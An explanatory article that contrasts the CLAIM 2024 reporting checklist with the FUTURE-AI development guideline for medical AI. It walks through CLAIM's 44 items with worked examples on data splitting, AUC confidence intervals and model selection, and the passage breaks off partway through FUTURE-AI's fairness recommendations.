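# CLAIM 2024 and FUTURE-AI: guidelines for artificial intelligence studies in medical imaging, and how to choose between them

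## What a reporting guideline is and where CLAIM and FUTURE-AI came from

CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, lists the information researchers should report when they publish a study of AI software for medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans or pathology slides. Three radiologists who edit journals in the field published it in 2020, and a larger group revised it in 2024. FUTURE-AI is a set of recommendations on how to design, build, test and run AI tools in healthcare. A network of European research projects wrote the first version, for medical imaging alone, in 2021. An international consortium published the current version, for healthcare in general, in the *BMJ* in February 2025. Both documents are numbered lists called guidelines, so readers can easily mistake one for a substitute for the other.

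CLAIM addresses an old problem in medical research, which is that papers omit details readers need. Suppose a paper reports that a program catches 95% of lung cancers on CT scans. If the authors omit which patients they included, how they confirmed who had cancer, and which scans they used to build the program and which to test it, a doctor cannot tell whether the figure would hold in her own hospital, and another team cannot repeat the work. The statistician Doug Altman wrote in the *BMJ* in 1996 that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Gary Collins, a medical statistician who has led the writing of several reporting guidelines, was still quoting this to researchers in a 2025 webinar (SESSTIM, 2025).

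Such gaps matter more in imaging AI than in most fields. According to *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a commentary from Sheffield, apparently minor differences in the data, such as the make of scanner or the ages of the participants, may change a model's performance dramatically. Readers need these details to know which conditions a reported performance figure applies to.

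### How an imaging AI study works

A team that wants software to find lung cancer on CT scans starts by collecting images, often from a hospital's archive, and setting rules on which patients to include. It then labels every scan with the right answer. The source of these answers, such as a biopsy result or the joint reading of a panel of radiologists, is the reference standard against which the team will judge the model. Many computer scientists call it "ground truth" instead. But a medical label may be uncertain, since two radiologists can disagree about the same shadow. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, which contains the revised checklist, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) therefore advise against the term "ground truth" because it suggests that one knows the absolute truth.

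Next the team divides the cases into training, tuning, and testing sets. It fits the model to the training data by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the reference standard. It uses the tuning data to make the remaining choices, such as how long to train and which of several candidate models to keep. It uses the testing data only at the end, to measure the final performance. Every choice the team makes by looking at a set of cases fits the model a little to the quirks of those cases, so only cases that played no part in any choice give a fair estimate of performance.

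Some authors use "validation" for tuning and others for the final test, so "we validated the model on 500 patients" can describe either. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word. They recommend "internal testing" when the test cases are held out from the same source as the training data, and "external testing" when they come from a completely separate source, such as another hospital. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, report that researchers often skip external testing and that performance commonly drops when they do it.

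The way a team splits its data can also make the result misleading. If one patient's scans land in both the training data and the testing data, the model can score well by recognising the patient. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review of AI for predicting the results of cancer immunotherapy, lists this among the field's common failures. Splitting by patient instead of by scan prevents it. The mistake doesn't show in the performance figures, so a reader can detect it only if the paper describes the split.

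The model gives each test scan a score, say between 0 and 1, and the team picks a threshold above which a scan counts as suspicious. If 100 of 1,000 test patients have cancer and the model flags 90 of them, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it catches, is 90%. If it clears 720 of the other 900, its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears, is 80%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. To describe the model across all thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) and measure the area under this "receiver operating characteristic" curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 means that the model separates the two groups perfectly.

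What these numbers mean for a hospital depends on who was in the test. In the example, the model flags 270 people, 90 with cancer and 180 without, so one flagged patient in three has the disease. In a screening programme where 10 people in every 1,000 have cancer, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 9 of them along with 198 people who are well, so only one flagged patient in 23 has the disease. The selection of cases can also change sensitivity and specificity themselves, because a test set of large, obvious tumours and clean scans makes a model look good. If a paper reports an AUC of 0.95 but not how the cases were chosen, readers can't judge either effect.

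### Three kinds of document

Researchers have written three kinds of document to deal with these weaknesses, which differ in who uses them and when. A reporting guideline lists the information a research paper must include. A conduct guideline explains how to design, build, test or run a study or tool. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that a reviewer uses to judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its results. The table uses illustrative wording to show how each would typically treat the division of the cases.

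| Kind of document | Who uses it, and when | On dividing the cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting guideline | Authors, while writing the paper | "State how you divided the cases, and whether by patient or by scan." | CLAIM |
| Conduct guideline | Researchers and developers, before and during the work | "Divide the cases by patient." | FUTURE-AI |
| Risk-of-bias tool | Reviewers, once the paper exists | "Could the way the authors divided the cases have inflated the result?" | PROBAST+AI, for prediction models |

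A bad study can therefore satisfy a reporting guideline. A team that tested its model on 40 patients from one hospital, with scans of the same people in the training data, complies on those points if it reports them plainly. The EQUATOR Network's *What are reporting guidelines?* (2025) states that such guidelines "are not design standards or tools for quality appraisal". They are useful because they make weaknesses visible. A reviewer using a risk-of-bias tool depends on this, and cannot judge how the cases were divided if the paper does not say.

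The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) looks after reporting guidelines for health research. It began work in 2008 and brings together researchers, journal editors, peer reviewers, research funders and guideline developers. It runs training courses, helps journals put guidelines into practice and, according to the network's *What we do and how we are organised*, researches how well papers report their methods. Collins is its current chair. Its best-known service is a free online library, which now lists more than 700 reporting guidelines, including CLAIM.

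The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* defines a reporting guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text whose developers must have used an explicit method and must explain how they arrived at the list. In practice, authors fill in the checklist as a form when the manuscript is nearly ready, noting beside each item where the information appears in the paper, and send it to the journal with the manuscript. If they leave an item out, they should explain why. Many journals require the form, and editors and peer reviewers use it to look for gaps.

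Reporting guidelines can also affect how a study is conducted. The EQUATOR Network recommends them to people who are still writing a study protocol, since a list of what they will have to disclose reminds them of decisions they have yet to make. A researcher who knows she must state whether she split her data by patient may well decide to split it that way, but the guideline only requires her to report what she did.

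### CLAIM in 2020

Reporting guidelines for medical research existed long before imaging AI did. CONSORT covers randomised trials, STROBE covers observational studies in epidemiology, and STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, covers studies of how well a test detects a disease. STARD's 2015 edition has 30 items. The last stage of an imaging AI study, when the team compares the model's answers with the reference standard, is much like a diagnostic accuracy study. The earlier stages, in which the team trains and tunes the model, have no counterpart in an ordinary diagnostic test. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* notes that the older guidelines were not written with the specific difficulties of AI in mind, such as overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training cases and then fails on new ones.

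John Mongan, Linda Moy and Charles Kahn published CLAIM in March 2020 to cover the whole process. They modeled it on STARD and gave it 42 items. CLAIM was the first reporting guideline written specifically for AI in medical imaging. In *Staking our CLAIM*, his announcement as editor of the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, Kahn wrote that CLAIM was meant for diagnosis, triage, image generation, image reconstruction and the computer analysis of written imaging reports, and for pathology, dermatology, ophthalmology and endoscopy as well as radiology. The journal's editorial board adopted it for submitted manuscripts straight away.

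The checklist spread quickly. Tejani and colleagues counted 275 PubMed articles that cited it as of February 2024. In some of them, researchers scored published papers by counting the checklist items each one reported, although the checklist was not designed for scoring.

One weakness of the 2020 version of CLAIM was that three experienced editors and researchers led its development without the formal survey of a large expert panel that more ambitious guidelines use. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 46 such documents, classes the development of the 2020 version as "partially collaborative" and that of CONSORT-AI, the AI extension of the guideline for randomised trials, as "comprehensive". The 2024 revision, which has 44 items, went through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts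 rates proposals anonymously over several rounds until its members agree.

### FUTURE-AI from 2021 to 2025

FUTURE-AI grew out of a different complaint, that hospitals were hardly using the tools researchers produced. Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021), in *FUTURE-AI*, pointed to a survey in Australia and New Zealand in which the vast majority of radiologists agreed that AI would improve their field, but over 80% of respondents had yet to use it in their daily work. They attributed this gap to distrust, some of which they thought reasonable. In one study, for example, a model that outlines the heart on scans had been trained on a group that was 80% White, and its average accuracy was 93% for White patients and 83% for Chinese patients.

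The 2021 FUTURE-AI paper came from five large European projects on AI in health imaging (EuCanImage, PRIMAGE, CHAIMELEON, INCISIVE and ProCAncer-I), which together formed the AI for Health Imaging (AI4HI) network. It drew on their experience to set out six principles whose initials spell FUTURE: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Under these it listed 55 checklist points for designers, developers, evaluators, users and regulators. The fairness points are typical of the list. One concerns documentation, but most are instructions for doing the work. Developers should collect data from several centres where possible, measure whether the model does worse for some groups, correct the training data or the model if it does, and keep checking after hospitals have installed the software.

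Lekadir and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that there were "no concrete guidelines and best practices" to guide AI development in medical imaging, although CLAIM had appeared the year before. Their statement is defensible only if a checklist for writing papers does not count as guidance for building tools. The group made that distinction explicit in the 2025 *BMJ* paper *FUTURE-AI*, where Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues write that CLAIM and several other reporting guidelines "do not provide best practices for the actual development and deployment" of AI tools, and offer FUTURE-AI to fill that gap. By then the consortium had grown to 117 experts from 50 countries and had replaced the 55 points with 30 recommendations. It had also widened the scope from imaging to healthcare because most of the recommendations applied there too.

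People who worked on each guideline agree that CLAIM is a reporting guideline and FUTURE-AI is a conduct guideline. Mongan, an author of both versions of CLAIM, is also an author of the 2025 FUTURE-AI paper, and so is Collins, who chairs the EQUATOR Network.

Reviewers of the literature still confuse reporting guidelines with other kinds of guidance. Cabello and colleagues class 26 of their 46 documents as reporting guides, including the 55-point form of FUTURE-AI, and only two as risk-of-bias tools. Ochman and colleagues include FUTURE-AI among their "reporting guidelines", although their own introduction correctly describes it as guidance on development, deployment and monitoring. Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, include FUTURE-AI in their guide but warn that it does not function as a reporting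 guideline. Risk-of-bias tools are also confused with reporting guidelines. *AID-RT*, a 2026 proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, lists PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline, and Lekadir and colleagues themselves mention PROBAST-AI in the same sentence as CLAIM.

The mistake causes practical problems in both directions. A team misreads CLAIM if it takes the completed checklist as evidence that its software is fit for patients. As *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns, completing a checklist does not certify clinical usefulness. A team that chooses FUTURE-AI as a reporting guideline when it starts writing will be too late to follow much of its advice, such as gathering data that represent the patients the tool will serve.

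## What CLAIM 2024 asks authors to report

Seven people wrote the 2024 update of CLAIM, including all three who wrote the 2020 version. This time they also surveyed a panel of 73 volunteers, among them physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians. The panel reviewed how appropriate and important each existing item was and helped to identify new ones. All but one member completed both rounds of the Delphi survey. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Checklist for AI in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) Consensus Panel*, a copy of the project's entry in a register of studies, the organisers had allowed for a third round and promised to give everyone who finished credit as a contributor, which may help explain why only one person dropped out. Tejani and colleagues do not state in their article how much agreement an item needed to be kept, or how the votes fell, so readers can't tell which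 items the panel nearly dropped.

The update consists of a form and a commentary. The form has 44 one-line items in the order of a research paper, each answered Yes, No or Not Applicable. Authors who answer Yes should give the page and line, and those who answer No or Not Applicable should explain why. The commentary describes what a full answer to each item contains. For example, item 19 on the form is only "How data were assigned to partitions", but the commentary also covers the proportions, the reason for choosing them, any systematic differences between the sets and the handling of class imbalance, where one group of patients far outnumbers another.

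### Title to study design (items 1 to 6)

CLAIM 2024 asks authors to name the AI technique in the title or abstract (item 1) and to write a structured abstract that includes the number of patients, the data sources and how they divided the cases (item 2). The introduction should describe current practice and the AI's intended role (item 3), then the study's aims and hypotheses (item 4). Tejani and colleagues want authors to fix the hypothesis in advance to limit data dredging, in which researchers try many comparisons and write up the ones that worked.

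Under item 5, authors report whether the study was prospective (the team planned it and then gathered the cases) or retrospective (the team used existing records). Under item 6, they state the study's goal and the model's intended use. A tool that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's worklist needs different evidence from a tool that makes the diagnosis. Authors who leave the use vague can claim success at whichever task has the best results.

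### Data (items 7 to 13)

CLAIM 2024 asks authors to name every source of data, including public collections and synthetic images, and to describe how well the data match the model's intended patients (item 7). It also asks for the criteria for including and excluding patients, with places, dates, care setting and demographics, and for whether the series was consecutive, random or convenience (item 8). A consecutive series contains every eligible patient in order of arrival. A convenience series contains the patients who were easiest to get, so it can easily leave out borderline cases and make the model look better than it is.

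Items 9 and 10 cover what the team did to the images before training. Item 9 covers preprocessing, which includes rescaling, changes to brightness and contrast settings, and the rules for removing outliers. If a team removed blurred scans as outliers, its results don't apply to a hospital where some scans are blurred. Item 10 covers the selection of subsets, such as a few slices from each scan or a cropped region. If a technician picked the CT slice that best showed each patient's lung nodule, the model only had to judge a nodule that somebody had already found. Authors must describe how they trained the people who made such selections, and justify how the manual step would fit the clinical question and work at a larger scale.

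Item 11, on removing patients' identities, concerns privacy law more than scientific error. Item 12 covers missing data. If a team filled gaps in patients' records with estimates, readers need to know how, because patients with incomplete records may differ from the rest, and the estimates can carry that bias into the model.

Item 13, the image acquisition protocol, is new in 2024. Authors report the scanner's manufacturer and the settings that matter for the type of scan, such as the sequence for MRI, the frequency for ultrasound, and the tube current and slice thickness for CT. These details allow another team to repeat the work and help readers see whether a model could have relied on differences between scanners. For example, if most of the patients with cancer came from a specialist centre with one make of scanner and most of the healthy people came from a clinic with another, a model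 can score well by telling the scanners apart. *AID-RT* cites this item as an example of how CLAIM suits imaging better than general-purpose documentation tools.

### Reference standard (items 14 to 18)

All the performance figures in the paper measure agreement with the reference standard, so mistakes in the reference standard affect them all. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that is right about every patient will have a measured accuracy of only 90%. A model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes will score higher than its true accuracy.

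CLAIM 2024 asks authors to describe how they obtained the reference standard precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it (item 14). Tejani and colleagues give "white matter lesion burden" as an example of a vague definition. Their better version lists each lesion's location, its size in three dimensions and the number of lesions on specified MRI sequences. For grades that depend on judgement, such as mild, moderate and severe, they want an atlas of examples. CLAIM 2024 also asks authors to explain why they chose this standard over the alternatives and what errors it may contain (item 15), and to state who did the labelling, how many people were involved, and what qualifications and instructions they had (item 16).

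Item 17 covers how the test set was labelled, including any software that helped. Some teams label thousands of scans by running a program over the written radiology reports. The program can misread a report, and the radiologist who wrote it may have missed something. Good results against such labels show that a model agrees with the program, which is weaker evidence than agreement with biopsies. Item 18 covers how much the labellers disagreed with one another, and with themselves on a second reading, and how the team settled the differences. If two experts agree on only 80% of scans, a reader should be suspicious of a model that matches one of them on 97%.

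The update also drops "ground truth" from these items and keeps only "reference standard". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Mongan, Moy and Kahn, 2020) had used both, in the heading "Ground Truth" and the phrase "ground truth reference standard". Tejani and colleagues trace "ground truth" to meteorology, where it means observations made on the ground rather than by instruments at a distance. They reject it because it implies false certainty. They also reject "gold standard", a term from economics, partly because many economies no longer have one. Another advantage of "reference standard" is that researchers who study diagnostic tests already use it, as does the STARD guideline.

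### Partitions and sample size (items 19 to 21)

Item 19 covers how the team divided its cases into training, tuning and testing data. Tejani and colleagues advise authors who use a public dataset to keep its established division so that readers can compare results between papers. They advise authors who release their own data to publish the division with it.

CLAIM 2024 uses "testing" and discourages "validation" because machine learning researchers use "validation" for tuning, while doctors may take it to mean a test against what is true. Park and Suh (2024), in *Reporting Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Studies in Healthcare*, note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models published the same year, avoids the problem by using "evaluation" instead. Park is one of the seven people who wrote the CLAIM update. The update isn't fully consistent on this point. It discourages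 "validation" outright in one place and only urges caution in another, and item 31 still requires authors to describe how they "validated" their explanation methods.

Under item 20, authors report the level at which they split the data into separate sets, such as the image or the patient. Tejani and colleagues recommend splitting at the patient level or higher, such as by hospital.

Splitting by image lets a model recognise patients it has already seen. If a team has 1,000 patients with four images each and randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, the chance that a test image's three companions from the same patient are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Only about six of the roughly 800 test images would therefore come from patients who are absent from the training data. Even with two images per patient, the overlap affects 80% of test images.

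The team can truthfully report an 80/20 random split under item 19, so readers can learn only from the answer to item 20 that the evaluation hardly tested the model.

Item 21 is the intended size of the testing data and how the team arrived at it. A small test set makes the result imprecise, and a commonly used formula from James Hanley and Barbara McNeil (1982) shows by how much. For an AUC of A, measured on P patients with the disease and N without it, the standard error SE is given by:

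SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (P × N)

Here Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random patients with the disease both score higher than a random patient without it. Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random patient with the disease scores higher than two random patients without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of A.

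For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 50 patients in each group, the standard error is 0.032 and the interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. With 200 in each group, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. Quadrupling the number of patients only halves the width of the interval. A true AUC of 0.85 would be compatible with the result of the smaller test but not with that of the larger one.

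The total number of cases can also mislead, because precision depends heavily on the size of the rarer group. If only 20 of 1,000 patients in a screening test set have cancer, the same formula gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.99, which is wider than the interval from 100 patients with 50 in each group. A reader therefore needs the number of patients in each group.

The 2020 version of the sample size item did not specify which data it covered. Park and Suh explain that the 2024 version covers only the testing data, whereas TRIPOD+AI requires authors to justify the size of the development data too. They think the usual sample size calculations may not suit modern deep learning, because teams often start with a model already trained on other images (transfer learning), and it is hard to calculate how many more cases such a model needs.

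### Model and training (items 22 to 27)

A reader should be able to rebuild the model from the details reported under these six items. Authors describe the model's structure completely, or cite a published one and list every change (item 22). They give the names and versions of the software (item 23) and state how they set the model's starting values (item 24). If those values came from transfer learning, they name the source so that a reader can check whether the earlier training included any of the test images.

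Item 25, on the training procedure, is one of the longest in the commentary. Authors report the artificial variations they made of their images (such as rotated copies), the rule for stopping training, the quantity that training optimised, and every hyperparameter. Hyperparameters are the settings that the team chooses and training doesn't adjust, such as the size of the step taken at each correction. Authors also state which ones they varied, over what range and by what search method. Tejani and colleagues suggest that a short script of the training code may convey all this more concisely.

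Under item 26, authors report how they chose the final model from the ones they trained. This can reveal whether they chose it by its test results, which inflates the published performance. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true AUC of 0.90, and compares them on a test set of 50 patients with the disease and 50 without. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.96 by luck. In practice the models make many of the same errors on the same patients, so the gain is smaller, but the published figure will still be too high. A team avoids this by choosing the model on the tuning data, but if the paper gives no selection method, readers can't tell which data the team used.

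Some teams combine several models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their outputs. Under item 27, they describe each model in as much detail as they would a single model, along with its weight in the ensemble.

### Evaluation (items 28 to 34)

CLAIM 2024 asks authors to name their performance measures and explain why these suit the clinical question (item 28). If 2% of people in a screening programme have cancer, software that clears everybody is 98% accurate but misses every cancer. Authors also report how uncertain their figures are (item 29), for example with intervals like those in the sample size example. They test how far the results depend on the team's assumptions or the model's starting conditions (item 30). If retraining the model from a different random start lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84, the original figure was partly luck.

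Item 31 covers methods for explaining the model's output, such as a heat map of the image regions that influenced it. CLAIM 2024 asks authors who used such a method to describe it and state how they checked it, because a heat map can look convincing to a doctor without reflecting how the model works.

Items 32 and 33 cover internal and external testing. For internal testing, authors report whether performance was consistent between the training data and the test data. An AUC of 0.99 on the first and 0.83 on the second is a sign of overfitting. For external testing, they describe the outside data and any differences in labelling. Authors who did no external testing should note this as a limitation and justify it.

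Item 34 covers the registration of clinical trials. Many medical journals require researchers to enter a trial in a public register before the first patient enrols. Tejani and colleagues recommend registration because it prevents redundant studies and lets other researchers contact the team. It also lets readers compare what the team planned to measure with what it published.

### Results (items 35 to 39)

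Several results items correspond to methods items, and readers can learn a lot by comparing them. Item 8 covers the rules for excluding patients, and item 35 covers the number of patients each rule removed, preferably shown in a flowchart. The flowchart may show, for example, that a harmless-sounding rule against "inadequate image quality" removed a third of the patients. Item 28 covers the measures the team chose, and item 37 covers the results on those measures. If the methods list sensitivity but the results give only accuracy, readers should ask why sensitivity is missing.

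CLAIM 2024 asks authors to describe the age, sex, ethnicity and illness of the cases in each partition and dataset (item 36). If the patients in an external test set have more advanced tumours than those in the training data, a good result there may only mean that the cases were easier. The guideline also asks for the model's performance in every partition and for any demographic subgroups (item 37). For classification tasks, it asks for the diagnostic accuracy with its uncertainty, including the groups for which the model worked best and worst (item 38). Reporting these results can reveal gaps like the one between White and Chinese patients in the heart-outlining model described earlier.

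Item 39 is the analysis of the model's mistakes. For a model that sorts patients into categories, this includes a confusion matrix, a table of predicted against actual categories. For the lung cancer example with 1,000 test patients, the matrix would show the 90 cancers the model caught, the 10 it missed, the 180 healthy people it flagged and the 720 it cleared. Tejani and colleagues also suggest showing examples of the errors. If all ten missed cancers were smaller than a centimetre, a doctor would learn not to rely on the software for cancers that small, which she could not learn from the overall sensitivity of 90%.

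### Discussion and other information (items 40 to 44)

CLAIM 2024 asks authors to list the study's limitations, including bias, statistical uncertainty and doubts about whether the results apply elsewhere (item 40). It also asks them to describe the model's possible clinical role and anything that might prevent hospitals from using it (item 41). Readers can compare this role with the one the team designed the model for (item 3). For example, a team that designs a model to assist radiologists and concludes that it could replace them has gone beyond its evidence.

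The last three items are outside the paper's argument. Authors give a reference to the full study protocol or further technical details (item 42), state where and on what conditions readers can get the software, trained model and data (item 43), and report the sources of funding and the funders' exact role (item 44). The funders' role matters because a reader may judge a result differently if the company that sells the software also analysed the data.

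### How 42 items became 44

In their summary of changes, Tejani and colleagues mention deleting one item and adding another, which would leave the total at 42. Comparing the two versions of the checklist line by line accounts for the two further items that bring it to 44.

| Subject | Number in 2020 | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title to selection of data subsets | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Definitions of data elements | 11 | dropped |
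| De-identification, missing data | 12–13 | 11–12 |
| Image acquisition protocol | none | 13 |
| Reference standard | 14–18 | 14–18 |
| How the team divided the data, and at what level | 20–21 | 19–20 |
| Intended sample size | 19 | 21 |
| Model, training and most of evaluation | 22–31 | 22–31 |
| Evaluation on internal data | none | 32 |
| Testing on external data | 32 | 33 |
| Registration | 40 | 34 |
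| Results and discussion | 33–39 | 35–41 |
| Study protocol | 41 | 42 |
| Availability of software, model and data | none | 43 |
| Funding | 42 | 44 |

The deleted item required authors to define each of the model's data inputs and outputs, with reference to shared dictionaries of standard definitions. Of the three new items, only the one on image acquisition appears in the summary of changes. Internal testing and the availability of software and data also now have their own items. The checklist has 44 items in total, 41 of them kept from the old version.

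Some item numbers also cover different content now. Item 17 was "Annotation tools" in 2020 and is now the annotation of the test set as a whole. The renumbering can confuse readers who compare studies of how well papers follow CLAIM. In a study that used the 2020 version, item 20 is how the team assigned its data, and item 21 is the separation of patients.

Several panel members pointed out that some items do not apply to every study, which led to the Not Applicable answer. The 2020 form had dealt with this by adding "if applicable" to a few items, such as ensembling, and the update removes those words. Some authors had already been answering "not applicable", not always sensibly. One team that built a model with data from a hospital in Guangxi, China, marked eight items on the 2020 form as not applicable, including the measures of model performance and external testing. A study that builds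 a model always has some measure of performance, and external testing applied to this one whether or not the team did it. Authors must now explain each No or Not Applicable, which should make unjustified answers like these harder to give.

### Limits of the checklist

The panel decided not to extend CLAIM to radiomics, the computation of many numerical features from an image for use in a prediction model. Radiomics has its own reporting guideline, CLEAR. Radiopaedia's *CheckList for Evaluation of Radiomics Research (CLEAR)* describes it as a 58-item checklist endorsed by the European Society of Radiology.

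CLAIM also has no pass mark, and its form doesn't indicate which of the 44 items matter most. A paper that omits the funding statement is missing one item, as is a paper that omits the level of data separation, but only the second omission could hide a worthless result.

As with any reporting guideline, authors can satisfy some items by admitting a weakness, such as splitting the data by image under item 20. Item 33 is less clear, because a team without external testing could answer Yes and cite the page where it admits and justifies this, or answer No and explain why on the form. Two people scoring the same paper could reasonably disagree.

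Long items cause a similar difficulty. Critics of the 2020 version suggested splitting its complex items, but item 25 still covers about ten disclosures. An author who makes seven of them has to choose between Yes and No.

Parts of the commentary go beyond reporting. Tejani and colleagues tell authors to test models prospectively where possible, analyse robustness and put their code in a public repository. Authors can't follow most of this advice once a study is finished. Tejani and colleagues call the whole "a best practice checklist".

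Park and Suh point out that both CLAIM 2024 and TRIPOD+AI leave a gap in reporting how people use a model's output. They cite a study of skull fractures in children's X-rays in which AI assistance improved the diagnoses of trainee radiologists and emergency physicians but not those of the specialist paediatric radiologist. To repeat such a result, a hospital would need to know what the doctors saw and how they were meant to act on it. CONSORT-AI, the guideline for randomised trials, has an item on this, but CLAIM does not because it focuses on the performance of the model alone.

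### Generative and foundation models

CLAIM has no extension for generative AI or for foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The EQUATOR Network's library has Tejani and colleagues' update, with the 2020 list as its predecessor. Ochman and colleagues name several updates and extensions of radiology AI checklists in their 2026 review, but the 2024 update is the only one for CLAIM.

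Generative models are still within CLAIM's scope. When Kahn introduced the original checklist, he listed image generation among its uses. But many items assume that the authors trained the model. A team testing a commercial chatbot on X-rays usually can't know which images the developer used for training, so it can't answer item 20 with confidence. CLAIM also has no item for the exact wording of the prompt, which can change the model's answer.

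Park and Suh offered interim advice in 2024 for studies of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers should try to find out whether the test data were in the model's training data, and report what they learn. They should give their prompts in full, explain how they wrote them, and state whether they put each question in a new session, since earlier exchanges influence later answers. They should also describe how they handled stochasticity, the tendency of these models to give different answers to the same question. Park and Suh cite as a good example a study that tested ChatGPT on 87 exam-style radiology questions. The researchers explained that the questions weren't publicly accessible, ran the whole set in three separate sessions, used the first session for the main analysis, and measured how well the three agreed.

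A full guideline followed in February 2026. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) applies to medical studies of such models, including imaging studies. Its authors include Kahn, Moy, Park, Tejani and Klontzas, who all worked on the CLAIM update. Its six sections cover model specification, prompt design, control of stochasticity, dataset integrity, evaluation of outputs, and implementation. Mese and colleagues intend REFINE to complement CLAIM, which they consider a sound basis for study design, reference standards and performance measures but limited in its coverage of prompts and stochasticity.

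They published more about their Delphi process than the CLAIM team did. An item needed the support of at least 75% of the panel, and 54 experts completed both rounds. All 39 items in the first draft reached that level immediately, and the list then grew to 44. CLAIM 2024 also has 44 items, so the number alone doesn't identify which checklist a paper used. The panel also chose four possible answers, Yes, Partial, No and Not Applicable, so authors can accurately mark an item they have only partly reported.

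## What FUTURE-AI asks developers to do

FUTURE-AI has 30 recommendations. Twenty-three fall under the six principles of the 2021 version, and seven under a new "general" heading. In the *BMJ* paper, Lekadir and colleagues explain each recommendation in a paragraph and then list practical steps with examples. The recommendations are broad, and nearly all the numbers are in the examples.

### How the consortium agreed on the list

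The work began with six groups of three people from the European imaging projects behind the 2021 version. Each group took one principle, read the literature and proposed six to ten practices. Some proposals overlapped. For example, the fairness and robustness groups both wanted developers to train on representative data. After merging the duplicates, the groups had 55 recommendations.

The consortium then grew to 72 members, who rated each recommendation in an online survey on a five-step scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept recommendations with more than 90% agreement for further discussion. They merged some of the others and discarded those that drew heavy criticism, mostly ones that prescribed a specific method. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points of dispute. In the next round the members widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare,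 and the list grew to 30, partly because they added six on general matters such as privacy and regulation.

Next, the members rated each recommendation as either "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for proof-of-concept tools and once for deployable tools. The paper's appendix, *A glossary of main terms used in the FUTURE-AI guideline*, defines the two by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (a product in routine use). Proof-of-concept tools are at levels 1 to 4 and are meant to show that an idea is feasible. Deployable tools are at levels 5 to 9 and are meant for clinical practice. The consortium wanted to leave researchers some freedom while a tool is still experimental.

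The organisers then asked 44 experts who had not worked on the list to review it. These included patient advocates and regulatory specialists, and many were from Africa, Latin America and Asia. When the reviewers did not clearly agree, it was usually because they had misread a recommendation or found it unclear. Four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes. In the final vote, the consortium's 117 members approved every recommendation with less than 5% disagreement, mostly about which of the two levels to assign.

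This vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because most of the voters had helped to write the text they were approving. The voters were the 72 members from the survey, some of the 44 reviewers and several late recruits. Reviewers who disliked the whole project also had little reason to join.

Three disputes shaped the final list. One was over whether every developer should test for adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, that make a model give the wrong answer. Many members saw these attacks as a cybersecurity problem, so the consortium moved them into General 2, on privacy and security. Manufacturers and hospitals should protect a tool against attacks and check the protection regularly, but the list has no separate recommendation to test every model by attacking it.

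Members also considered requiring third parties to conduct the clinical evaluation but dropped the idea as impractical on a large scale, especially where money and staff are short. This concession matters most, because a company can follow all 30 recommendations while evaluating its own product. The nearest safeguard is Usability 4, which has independent end users try out the tool.

The third dispute was over whether to evaluate a tool at many centres or at the hospital that will use it. The final list includes both, as Universality 3 and Universality 4.

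### Fairness

According to the fairness principle, a tool should perform equally well for different groups of patients. Lekadir and colleagues accept that perfect fairness may be impossible, so they ask developers to find differences in performance between groups, reduce them and report any that remain.

Under Fairness 1, the team lists possible sources of bias at the design stage, with help from patients, clinicians and ethicists. Age and sex belong on almost any list. Other sources depend on the application, such as skin colour for a tool that detects skin cancer, or breast density for one that detects breast cancer. Under Fairness 2, the team collects this information about its patients and records which hospital and machine each image came from. It needs the patients' consent and an ethics committee's approval, because the more a dataset contains about a person, the easier that person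 is to identify.

Under Fairness 3, the team measures the bias, tries to correct it and checks what the correction does to accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, rebalancing the training data removed a bias between the sexes but made the model perform worse. The paper's example of a fairness criterion is a statistical parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1. The difference is the share of one group that the model flags minus the share it flags of the other. If a model flags 26% of men and 18% of women, the difference is 0.08, which meets the criterion.

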